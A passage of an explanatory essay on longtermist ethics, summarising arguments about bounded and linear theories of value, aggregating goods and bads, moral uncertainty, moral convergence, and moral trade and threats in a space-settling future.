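*e*<sup>−*B*/*k*</sup>(1 − *e*<sup>−*x*/*k*</sup>).

The factor in front is the same for all our options, so it doesn't affect the fraction of our potential that each one achieves. If *k* is the amount of good in one common-sense utopia, that utopia achieves 63% of the most we could do, however many aliens there are. This kind of view therefore remains easygoing about size. Its weakness is that the factor is tiny when *B* is large, so someone unsure how much good the universe contains would have to act almost entirely on the unlikely possibility that it contains very little.

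Beckstead and Thomas raise the same objection against limits in general. In their example, the people of a utopia have good evidence that life was just as good in the past, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. They can choose a modest benefit for everyone if the records are true, or for only a few people if the conspiracy happened. If the records are true, the world is already so near the limit that the larger benefit adds almost nothing, so the second option may count as better. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could also count as trivial because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

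A large universe can have a similar straightening effect on theories that set no limit on total value. Average utilitarianism evaluates a world by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. If *Z* unaffected people have average wellbeing *z*, adding *N* people with average wellbeing *w* changes the overall average by

*N*(*w* − *z*) / (*Z* + *N*).

When *Z* is much larger than *N*, the denominator is nearly constant and the change is almost proportional to *N*. Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism then agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is *z*, and that several egalitarian theories also come to agree with additive theories.

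They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have died since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming 10<sup>11</sup> were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. For all vertebrates over the last 500 million years, they estimate at least 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> deaths. To show how past lives affect the result, they consider ten billion present people with average wellbeing 1 and a possible future of 10<sup>17</sup> people with average wellbeing 2, which has a 50% chance of being lost. With no past population, an average utilitarian should give up about 0.00000002 of present average wellbeing to cut that risk by one in a hundred million. With a past population of 10<sup>20</sup> whose average wellbeing is zero, an average utilitarian should give up 0.2, a fifth of the present average.

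This makes average utilitarianism much more concerned with survival, but the effect on fussiness is less certain. Suppose common-sense utopia lasts a billion years and people live for a hundred years each, so that it contains 10<sup>18</sup> lives. If these are as good as lives in the best feasible future, and past animals had an average wellbeing of zero, the utopia achieves about 60% of the possible gain if the background population includes only mammals, and 0.2% if it includes all vertebrates. An average utilitarian's verdict on utopia might therefore depend on whether fish have wellbeing. Large alien populations would make average utilitarianism fussy, but nobody knows whether they exist.

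### A limit on the difference humanity makes

One way to avoid this is to ignore what happens elsewhere. On a *difference-making* view, the limit on value applies only to the difference that humanity makes to the universe. Forethought compares humanity's domain to one of many bubbles rising from the ocean floor, where only what happens inside that bubble counts. Such a view can be easygoing if the limit is low enough for common-sense utopia to come close to it, but a very high limit would again make the view nearly linear over the range we can reach.

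Tarsney and Thomas object to a similar restriction, which counts only the people in a decision-maker's causal future. They argue that it abandons the simple aim of making the world a better place and can put people with identical values and information in conflict. Suppose two average utilitarians apply this restriction, one deciding now and one later. The first can create either a person with wellbeing 0 who will die before the second decision or a person with wellbeing −1 who will live after it. The second can then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

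If the first decision-maker creates the person at 0, the second will ignore that finished life and choose one person at 6, making the average 3 from the first decision-maker's point of view. If the first creates the miserable person instead, the second will choose three people at 5, since this gives an average of 3.5 rather than 2.5. The first decision-maker therefore creates the miserable life to influence the second. Both would have thought it better to have the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

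A more basic problem appears under uncertainty. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a coin toss. The table shows the total goodness of the world under each option, where *x* is any positive number.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

B is better for the world as a whole. Both options give a 50% chance of 10, but the other outcome is 20 under A and something higher, 20 + *x*, under B. B therefore *stochastically dominates* A, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some. But A makes a difference of 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B makes a difference of either 0 or 20 + *x*. If a difference of *d* has the value *d*/(*d* + 10), A is worth 0.5, and B is worth less than 0.5 no matter how large *x* is.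 The difference-making view therefore ranks A higher even if B offers a 50% chance of a world billions of times better.

People who all hold such a view can also make choices that together lead to an outcome they all consider worse. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who each choose between a safe option, which saves two lives but causes a small harm, and a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both people gamble, they are certain to save four lives, as many as if both chose the safe option, and they cause no harm. But on the curve above, each will choose the safe option as long as the harm is equivalent to less than a third of a life.

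These results are damaging for someone who wants the universe to contain as much good as possible. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, but leave open whether other moral considerations could support them. Someone who values humanity for its own sake, as Frick does, might care about what humanity makes of its future without claiming to maximise the good of the universe. *Better difference-making views*, a forum post, describes repairs to the approach, but most make the comparison between two options depend on whether a third is available.

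### Adding goods and bads separately or together

Even a low limit on humanity's difference doesn't guarantee an easygoing view. A future contains bads, such as lives of suffering, as well as goods, and a theory can combine them in two ways. Under *separate aggregation*, it applies the curve to the total goods and to the total bads, then subtracts the second result from the first. Under *joint aggregation*, it subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the curve to what is left.

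For example, suppose that an amount *x* of goods has value *x*/(*x* + 1). Consider a future with ten units of goods and one of bads, and another with five units of goods and no bads. Under separate aggregation, the mixed future is worth 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 and the pure one 5/6 = 0.83. Under joint aggregation, the mixed future is worth 9/10 = 0.9, which is more than the pure one.

The gap becomes extreme in large civilisations. One unit here is the amount of good in a common-sense utopia around one star, so that utopia scores 0.5, the threshold for being mostly great. A bad star system is assumed to be as bad as the utopia is good. The table compares several futures and also gives each one's score on a linear view.

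| Future | Linear | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 10<sup>−22</sup> | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, one of them bad | almost 1 | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, ten of them bad | almost 1 | 0.09 | almost 1 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, a quarter of them bad | 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, half of them bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
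| The same, plus one common-sense utopia | 10<sup>−22</sup> | almost 0 | 0.5 |

Under separate aggregation, one bad system among 10<sup>22</sup> is enough to keep the future from being mostly great, because the goods are already so near their limit that the other systems cannot make up for it. At the same proportion, today's world, with a total wealth of about $400 trillion, could spend only about four millionths of a cent on bad things. (MacAskill's figure of less than a ten-millionth of a cent would be right in dollars.) The view is even stricter if the badness of suffering has no limit. If the goods are capped at 1 and each bad system counts as −1, a future with ten bad systems has a value of −9.

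Forethought's conclusion that separate aggregation is fussy holds for a civilisation that spreads everywhere, but the view is much easier to satisfy if civilisation stays small. Suppose one part in a million of a civilisation's resources always goes to bads. A civilisation with a thousand star systems scores 0.998, since its bads use only a thousandth of one system's resources. With 10<sup>22</sup> systems, it scores almost zero. A separate-aggregation view is therefore fussy only if expansion is likely or if even small societies usually contain serious bads. It also gives a civilisation that can't eliminate suffering a strong reason not to expand, whereas a linear view favours expansion.

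Joint aggregation is easygoing under almost any assumptions, as shown by the row in which a quarter of the systems are bad. The last two rows show its main defect, which Forethought calls "scale-tipping". When goods and bads exactly balance across 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, the future is as good as extinction. Adding a single happy society then makes it mostly great, although half of the systems are still as bad as before. If we had set the scale so that common-sense utopia scored 0.9, the same addition would have made the future near-best. It is very hard to believe that one more society could make such a difference amid so much suffering.

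### How a limit on goods can favour extinction

Forethought rejects any meaningful limit on how bad things can get, although adding one might seem to make these views less extreme. In a world already close to the lower limit, a separate-aggregation view could recommend adding any amount of further suffering for the sake of a small good. A joint-aggregation view could recommend a gamble with an even chance of vastly more suffering and an even chance of cancelling out the suffering that already exists. Both recommendations seem plainly wrong. Beckstead and Thomas are also especially sceptical of lower limits, since many earlier bad years don't seem to make another year of a bad life matter less.

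Without a lower limit, though, the possible losses are far larger than the possible gains. Suppose that a best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst feasible future −10,000. If the probability of the worst future is *q* and we are otherwise certain of the best, the expected value is

(1 − *q*) − 10,000*q*,

which is negative whenever *q* exceeds 1 in 10,001. Extinction, at 0, would then be better in expectation. On a linear view that puts the worst future at −1, the probability would have to exceed one half.

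A theory of this kind can count most futures as mostly great and still give a negative value to F, the expected value of the future if we survive. Suppose 90% of surviving futures score 0.9, one in a thousand scores −10,000, and the rest score zero. F is then 0.81 − 10 = −9.19. Survival is harmful in expectation on this theory, and preventing the worst futures matters more than anything else, so easygoing theories don't guarantee that survival is the more important problem.

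Forethought considers it strange that the most plausible easygoing view is unusually likely to favour extinction. MacAskill notes that humanity's extinction might not be an improvement if aliens would settle our part of the universe in our absence and would be even more likely to create a terrible future. And even if extinction had higher expected value, it would not follow that causing it is permissible. Still, the tendency to favour extinction counts against a theory whose main appeal was its fit with ordinary intuitions about what makes a future good.

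### When it is unclear which theory is right

Each of these theories has a serious defect, so it would be unreasonable to be certain of any of them. Forethought considers someone who gives equal credence to three versions of utilitarianism. The first sets no limit on value, the second limits it both above and below, and the third limits it only above. The table gives Forethought's illustrative values, where 0.0001 stands for any very small positive number.

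| Theory | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Limits above and below | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Limit above only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

The simplest approach is to average each column. Common-sense utopia then scores (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.533, so it is as good as a 53.3% chance of a best feasible future and a 46.7% chance of extinction. It counts as mostly great even though it has almost no value under one of the three theories.

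But this average assumes that the step from extinction to a best feasible future matters equally on all three theories, and nothing in the theories supports that assumption. Multiplying every number in one row by a thousand would change the average without changing that theory's ranking of prospects. To combine the theories, we need some further reason for putting them on one scale.

Forethought tests several methods on a choice between two options:

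- The *safety-focused* option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The *upside-focused* option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

Suppose that eutopia has the value of a best feasible future and dystopia that of the worst. If value has no limits, the safety-focused option is worth about 0.05 and the upside-focused option 0.6. If value is limited both above and below, the safety-focused option is worth 0.77 and the upside-focused option 0.6. If value is limited only above, the safety-focused option is still worth 0.77, but the upside-focused option is worth −999.3. The safety-focused option is therefore better under two of the three theories, by about 1,000 in the last case.

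The next table gives the averages calculated from these values when the theories agree on the size of one particular difference. Only averages in the same row can be compared, because each method uses its own units.

| What the theories agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best feasible future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best feasible future | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Worst feasible future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
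| One standard deviation, four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| One standard deviation, dystopia very unlikely | 0.81 | −0.83 |
| Pairwise judgements | 167 | 1,667 |

The ranking reverses from one method to another. Forethought doubts the three methods that fix the distance in value between two extreme outcomes, because their results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If we fix the distance from extinction to the best future, this discovery would shrink the value of every familiar benefit on the unlimited theory by a factor of a billion. The theory would then lose nearly all influence over ordinary decisions. It seems absurd that discovering more opportunities for good should reduce the theory's influence in this way.

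Normalising by standard deviation gives each theory the same typical spread of value across possible futures, so that no theory has higher stakes in general than another. Forethought finds this more plausible, and on its assumptions the safety-focused option comes out slightly ahead. The two rows in the table show how much the result depends on the probabilities. In the second row, the chances are 1% for eutopia, 49% for common-sense utopia and 0.01% for dystopia, with extinction making up the rest. Because dystopia is rare, it adds less to the spread on the theory with only an upper limit. That theory therefore gets more weight, and the large negative value it assigns to the 10% risk determines the result. It is also unclear whether this method avoids the problem of the expanding universe, because a larger universe would widen the spread on the unlimited theory unless the probabilities had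 already allowed for it.

The pairwise method starts from judgements about where theories seem to agree. The unlimited theory and the theory with only an upper limit treat suffering in the same way, so the worst future should be equally bad on both, which means multiplying every value on the unlimited theory by 10,000. The two theories with an upper limit treat goods in the same way, so their values stay as they are. The unlimited theory then largely determines the result, and the upside-focused option comes out ahead by a factor of ten.

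On the methods it finds most plausible, Forethought concludes, the unlimited theory has more at stake between extinction and a best feasible future than either of the others. If so, fussy theories should count for more than their probability alone suggests. Beckstead and Thomas reach a related result without choosing a scale. Suppose that a person's preferences obey expected utility theory, that the theories they find credible do too, and that the person follows the theories whenever all of them agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then shows that the person's own value function must be a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

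*u* = *α*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *α*<sub>*n*</sub>*u*<sub>*n*</sub>,

with every weight above zero. If one of the functions has no upper limit, the sum normally has none either, however small its weight. Any credence at all in a reckless theory makes the person reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas recognise that this could equally be a reason to reject the method. Some philosophers think we should act on the single theory we find most credible, which avoids the problem but means ignoring a theory with 49% credence whenever its rival has 51%. MacAskill mentions another way to reduce the influence of unlimited theories. Someone who didn't yet know what the universe was like would want those theories to have the most influence in worlds where we could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. In exchange, the theories would have very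 little influence in our world.

The choice of scale greatly affects the comparison between survival and flourishing. Suppose F is 0.01 on a linear theory and 0.8 on an easygoing one, and the chance of survival is 0.8. On the linear theory alone, the flourishing problem is 396 times as large as the survival problem. If a best feasible future has the same value on both theories, giving the easygoing one 10% credence raises the average F to 0.089 and lowers the ratio to 41. At 50% credence, F is 0.405 and the ratio is about 6. But if a best feasible future is worth 10,000 times as much on the linear theory, the ratio is still about 393 even at 50% credence.

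## Whether future people would find out what is best and act on it

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that F could be high even if only a tiny share of the futures we might drift into are mostly great, because people might deliberately aim at one of those futures or some other force might lead there. They use flight as an example. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight and kept correcting their designs. Wings also evolved more than once in animals, without anyone aiming at flight.

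On a fussy theory, F depends mostly on how many people with power would try to work out which future is best, succeed, and want that future. This matters less on an easygoing theory, because a wide range of futures would be good enough that nobody has to aim carefully for one.

### Wanting the best, whatever it turns out to be

Suppose Alice gives money to the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she learned that something else was better, she might keep giving to the poor because poverty is what she cares about, or she might switch because she wanted all along to do whatever is best. Philosophers call this second motive wanting the good *de dicto*. They call wanting particular good things, such as reducing poverty, wanting the good *de re*.

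Someone who wants the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever is best, has a reason to check whether they are pursuing the right goods. People attached only to particular goods will reach a narrow target only if those goods happen to be the right ones. Many philosophers nevertheless consider wanting the good *de dicto* a kind of fetish. They point out that a decent person visits a sick friend for the friend's sake, not because visiting is the best available act.

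Forethought calls the most hopeful possibility "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power come to hold the right moral view and are moved to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that a mostly-great future would follow. If such convergence were likely, even a world dictator might reflect for long enough, come to want the right things, and create such a future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay believed this.

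The claim applies only under reasonably good conditions. Competition between groups might determine the future without anyone choosing it, or false ideas might spread because they are catchy and hard to abandon. An early lock-in could leave later generations unable to act on what they learn.

### Present agreement and past progress

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Many of their disputes are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

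Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what they are for. That agreement could end once people can design new kinds of minds and have to choose between theories of wellbeing.

Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after years of pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

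Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may move much further apart as they reflect more. They compare people to two walkers who set off from the same place and must still be close after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. In a note, Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. On that model, a hundred times as much reflection would leave people's views ten times as far apart on average.

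The model illustrates the worry but doesn't support it, because it assumes that no view attracts people more than any other. If good arguments pulled everyone even weakly towards the same point, the distance would eventually stop growing. The two sides disagree about whether such a pull exists.

Past moral progress might be evidence that future people would find out what is best and act on it. Over the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, extended rights to women and adopted democracy. The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, finds that industrial and then post-industrial societies tend to move towards secular values and self-expression. But modern people are bound to think that history has moved in the right direction, because they judge it by the values it produced, and people would think the same if it had produced different values.

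Some possible explanations for the trend also give little hope for the distant future. Liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the Second World War and the Cold War. They may suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could fade once AI does the work. Or trade may have rewarded countries for resembling one another. The notes to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also cite some evidence of divergence. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that over the last 40 years Western countries had become more accepting of divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia, while acceptance in Africa and Asia had stayed level or fallen.

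On some moral views, recent history is partly a decline. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, more than a billion people would now live in the United States, and a total utilitarian might regard the smaller actual population as an enormous loss. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills over 70 billion land animals a year.

Perhaps the best reason for doubt is that much past progress came about because enslaved people, women and workers organised, protested and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them. A digital mind could, but its designers might make it enjoy its servitude and never complain.

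### Advice from superintelligent AI

Bostrom once compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, to suggest that they can barely do philosophy at all. If moral disagreement persists because ethics is too hard for human brains, superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) could help a great deal. It could correct factual errors, point out bad reasoning and simulate what each of us would believe after a million years of thought.

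Forethought expects AI to become better at ethics than any human but doubts that this would lead everyone to agree. People who start from different intuitions and trust different ways of reflecting could reach different conclusions without making any mistake. Many would also limit their reflection, much as politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong.

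Others might ignore the results of reflection. If you were buying a birthday present for your partner and suspected that after countless years of reflection you would no longer see why your partner's interests should come before a stranger's, you would probably still buy the present.

In *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, Stefan Torges thinks values change only through the experience of reflecting, which takes human lengths of time. AI can therefore speed up learning but not this change in values, which he calls "becoming". For example, an AI might tell someone that with more thought they would come to value a certain crystal structure above everything else, but hearing this would not make them value it. Even if there are moral facts, people who learn them still have to want to act on them.

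The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* is more optimistic. It argues that we should reflect before settling space, and that this needn't take long once AI can do the intellectual work. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and would leave most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AIs that change their priorities in response to moral arguments. Human reluctance would then be a problem only at the start, when people would have to choose an AI knowing that it might come to want things they find repellent. Torges points out that no AI can make that choice for them.

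### Wealth and patience

Most people want things for themselves and also want, perhaps weakly, to do some good. As they get richer, they will probably spend a larger share of each extra dollar on doing good, because a tenth house adds less to its owner's life than the first did, while saving a thousandth child matters as much as saving the first.

Economists can represent such a person with a *quasilinear* utility function,

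*U* = *f*(*x*) + *y*,

where *x* is spending on oneself and *y* is spending on others. Each extra dollar of *x* adds less than the one before, while each dollar of *y* always adds 1. Take *f*(*x*) = 200√*x*. The last dollar spent on oneself then adds 100/√*x*, which is more than 1 until *x* reaches $10,000. Someone with $10,000 gives nothing away, someone with $20,000 gives half, and someone with $1 million gives 99%.

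Weakly altruistic people start giving only at a higher level of wealth. If a dollar spent on others adds 0.1 instead of 1, giving starts at $1 million, and a person with $100 million still gives away 99%. Since AI might make the people who control resources millions of times richer than we are, even those who are only faintly altruistic could end up giving away most of what they own.

The reply is that very wealthy people would tend to spend on whichever preference weakens most slowly as it is satisfied, and this need not be an altruistic one. They might want ever longer lives, more copies of themselves, bigger monuments than their rivals have, or a collection of galaxies. In the formula, a collector who gets 1.01 from every dollar spent on galaxies, however much they spend, would never give anything away. Ideological projects can also absorb unlimited resources, whether or not they do any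 good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find some evidence for this reply in how billionaires behave. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they earn $800 billion a year, of which they donate around $50 billion, or 6%. The donation figure is rough. It is based on an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022, and on the assumption that billionaires, who hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, gave the same share of its donations.

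But billionaires save most of their income, and they may give between 20% and 50% of what they spend. That seems the better comparison, since saving only postpones the choice between spending on oneself and on others. The 6% figure is therefore weaker evidence against the argument from wealth than it seems. Even the higher share doesn't show that rich people would support the right causes.

Altruists might also gain influence by being patient. Someone who cares about future people as much as present ones has more reason to save, and savings grow. If patient people own 1% of the world's wealth and it grows at 5% a year while everyone else's grows at 3%, they will own half of all wealth after about 240 years. This won't help if the most important decisions come within decades, and selfish people and fanatics can be patient too.

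### The dilemma about moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence doesn't depend on these trends. They consider what would follow if moral realism were true, and then if it were false.

If there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, we have no particular reason to expect them to match what humans want. The correct view may strike most people as strange or even alien. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If so, people may avoid learning moral facts that would motivate them to act against their own interests, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it, in which case everyone might know the moral facts without acting on them.

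If there are no moral facts independent of our preferences, the best future for you is the one you would prefer, perhaps after an ideal process of reflection. You would then be more motivated to pursue what is best, but other people would no longer have a reason to arrive at the same preferences. Even two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Parfit observed that quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If pleasures are so varied and nothing outside our preferences ranks them, two people would agree on the best one only by luck.

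People may also disagree about how to reflect. Some give great weight to simplicity, others to first intuitions, and some hardly mind being inconsistent. An antirealist could say there is one correct way to reflect, but this would bring back the kind of objective standard antirealists set out to avoid.

The antirealist half of the dilemma also depends on the premise that the best experiences produce far more value per unit of resources than nearly all others. Forethought defends this premise. If it were false, and many different experiences were almost as good as the best by this measure, the two utilitarians could disagree about details and still each get most of what they wanted.

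Several philosophers have defended views that make convergence more likely. Michael Smith held in *The Moral Problem*, quoted in the unsigned working draft *Should we expect moral convergence?*, that claims about what we have reason to do are true only if fully rational creatures would come to want the same things. He thought we could have some confidence that they would. David Sobel denies that convergence is likely but thinks that what is valuable for a person depends on what that person would want under ideal conditions.

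One view, in the tradition of Peter Railton, is that moral truths are the practices on which societies settle for non-accidental reasons. Societies that converged in this way would then be right by definition. But anyone who could influence where societies settled could then also change what was right, which is hard to believe. The process may also depend on people having roughly equal power, which might not last.

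Realists can reply that reasoners may find moral truths as compelling as mathematical ones, which mathematicians accept, however strange, when they see the proofs. In one version of this reply, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think has some merit, we notice the goodness of an experience directly by having it. People who explored many kinds of experience would then learn which were best, whatever their starting point. But they might not explore widely enough. If some unusual state of matter supported experiences a hundred times better than any others, a civilisation that never tried it would miss almost all the value it could have had.

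Some readers of drafts gave an antirealist reply. They expected that after reflection they would want other people to get whatever those people wanted, so the details of those wants would hardly matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever, since both people will change enormously. The comparison seems unfair to people whose goodwill extends to strangers, but even they must decide how many people there should be and what wants to give them.

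The dilemma makes it unlikely that nearly everyone will agree. It is much less of an obstacle to some people finding the right view and acting on it, because a small minority may care enough about morality to accept strange conclusions.

### Moral trade

A minority might be enough if it can bargain. In moral trade, parties with different moral views make an exchange that each believes makes the world better. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering.

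The possible gains in space are far larger. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a few total utilitarians want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy lives. The majority can keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach, which gives each side nearly everything it wants. The utilitarians could afford this even if they started with a small share of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else would bid for distant galaxies.

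Trade works best when the parties value different things. Some may prefer nearby resources or habitable planets, while others may care more about having resources soon or avoiding risk. Two groups can also share the same resources by creating a "hybrid good". If one group values bliss and the other wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise. AI could help enforce agreements and find deals that nobody would notice today.

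It works much less well between groups with rival linear views. Suppose two such groups have one galaxy each, and a hybrid good would give each group 99% of the value it could get from a galaxy. Using both galaxies for the hybrid good would give each group 1.98 galaxies' worth of value instead of 1. At 60%, each would get 1.2, and below 50%, each would do better to use its own galaxy for what it values most. Two groups with equal resources can therefore at most double the value they get. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred different views at once.

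Similar views may be harder to reconcile than very different ones. For example, two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, but either could make a deal with environmentalists.

So on a linear theory, much depends on who else wants the distant galaxies. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a simple model with three kinds of powerful people. *Bodhisattvas* hold the right view and devote most of their resources to it. *Rivals* want just as many resources for something incompatible. *Easygoers* don't much care what happens far away. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal resources, the future achieves

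*B* / (*B* + *R*)

of its possible value. The number of easygoers makes no difference.

Nobody knows *B* or *R*. Forethought's rough guesses about commitment, method of reflection and starting intuitions imply that between one in four and one in a million people would be bodhisattvas. *Convergence and Compromise* guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population, so if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists make up about 1% of the people with linear preferences. If all of those altruists hold the right view and everyone else with linear preferences is a rival, the future achieves only about 1% of its possible value.

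The model also shows why a concentration of power could do so much harm. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival, and people come to power at random. The expected value is then 0.01% with a single ruler, about 1% with 100 powerful people, and 43% with 10,000, and it approaches 50% as the number grows further. Adding people helps because one bodhisattva among many easygoers can trade for nearly everything that matters.

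### Goods that everyone values a little

Trade might still succeed among people with linear preferences if they also share some goal. In their essay on moral public goods, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves, and values a galaxy devoted to a shared good, such as flourishing civilisations, only a thousandth as much. Without an agreement, they all simulate themselves. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of it, which they value a thousand times as much as one galaxy of simulations.

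A second example in the essay adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000. Each person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*,

where *x* is that person's spending on ordinary needs, *y* is their spending on simulations of themselves, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. Acting alone, people spend $400 on ordinary needs, the point at which another dollar adds only 0.025, and the rest on simulations. If everybody agrees to contribute, each dollar a person pays comes with $10 billion of the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to that person. This is twice what a dollar of simulations is worth, so the simulations disappear.

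| Who decides | Ordinary needs | Simulations of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The main difficulty is free-riding. Each person would most like the others to pay for the shared good so that he or she can keep spending on self-simulations. Governments now solve this with taxes. According to the essay, a voluntary substitute is surprisingly hard to design, even with superintelligent help. The result also depends on people's preferences. Those who always spend a fixed share of their budget on each kind of good would not spend more on the shared good if it became cheaper. The shared goal also has to be worth pursuing, since a population could agree on something worthless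 or cruel.

### Threats

Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob may think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there, whereas an ordinary trade would benefit both of them.

Even if people carry out only a few threats, the harm could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose 1% of resources go to producing the worst things possible and 99% to the best, and that extinction is worth 0. If goods and bads count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If each unit of bads counts a hundred times as much, the future is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

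People with good values may be especially vulnerable to threats, because they have more that others can threaten and may be unwilling to make threats themselves. They could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Laws against blackmail help today, but Forethought doubts that every group would accept a system strong enough to stop all threats, or that one would last. There is little public research on these threats, partly because discussing them may make them more likely.

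### Which theories reach a mostly-great future

Moorhouse and MacAskill combine these points with the distinctions between linear and bounded views, and between adding up goods and bads jointly and adding them up separately. The table shows whether they think trade would lead to a mostly-great future, assuming some people hold the right view and nothing prevents them from bargaining.

| The correct theory | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
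|---|---|---|
| Limited goods, joint aggregation, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Limited goods, joint aggregation, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Limited goods, separate aggregation | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, bads not weighted heavily | Unlikely, unless other groups' aims are compatible | Unlikely, unless other groups' aims are compatible |
| Linear, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless other groups' aims are compatible |

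The entry for separate aggregation without threats looks too hopeful. On such a view, ten bad star systems among 10<sup>22</sup> can be enough to ruin the future, and people create bad things for many reasons besides extortion, such as to get cheap labour from digital minds that suffer. Trade could help, because people who hold this view need few resources for good things and could spend the rest paying others to stop creating bad ones, but they would have to pay practically everyone.

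Some views are so easy to satisfy that a near-best future by their standards may require only a tiny share of the universe's resources. Someone unsure which view is right therefore has good reason to reserve a small share of resources for these views. Majority rule could prevent this if most people voted to ban goods that only a minority valued. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries forbid although a minority values them highly.

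### If nobody aims at the good

Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker, not their benevolence. Very few people have tried to make the whole world rich, yet it is far richer than it was. Perhaps people who seek only what is best for themselves could create a mostly-great future in the same way.

Self-interest could lead people to find out what is best and act on it if the value of the future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing and people recognise the best experiences by having them. Self-interested people would then find those experiences and fill their lives with them. But some of the best experiences may be available only to minds so unlike ours that nobody could become one and remain the same person. A self-interested person would have no reason to create such minds.

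Without both of those views, the connection is even weaker. Self-interest gives people no reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and it may give them a reason to create miserable servants. People may also misjudge their own interests. For example, even if hedonism is true, many would refuse to become machines for producing pleasure.

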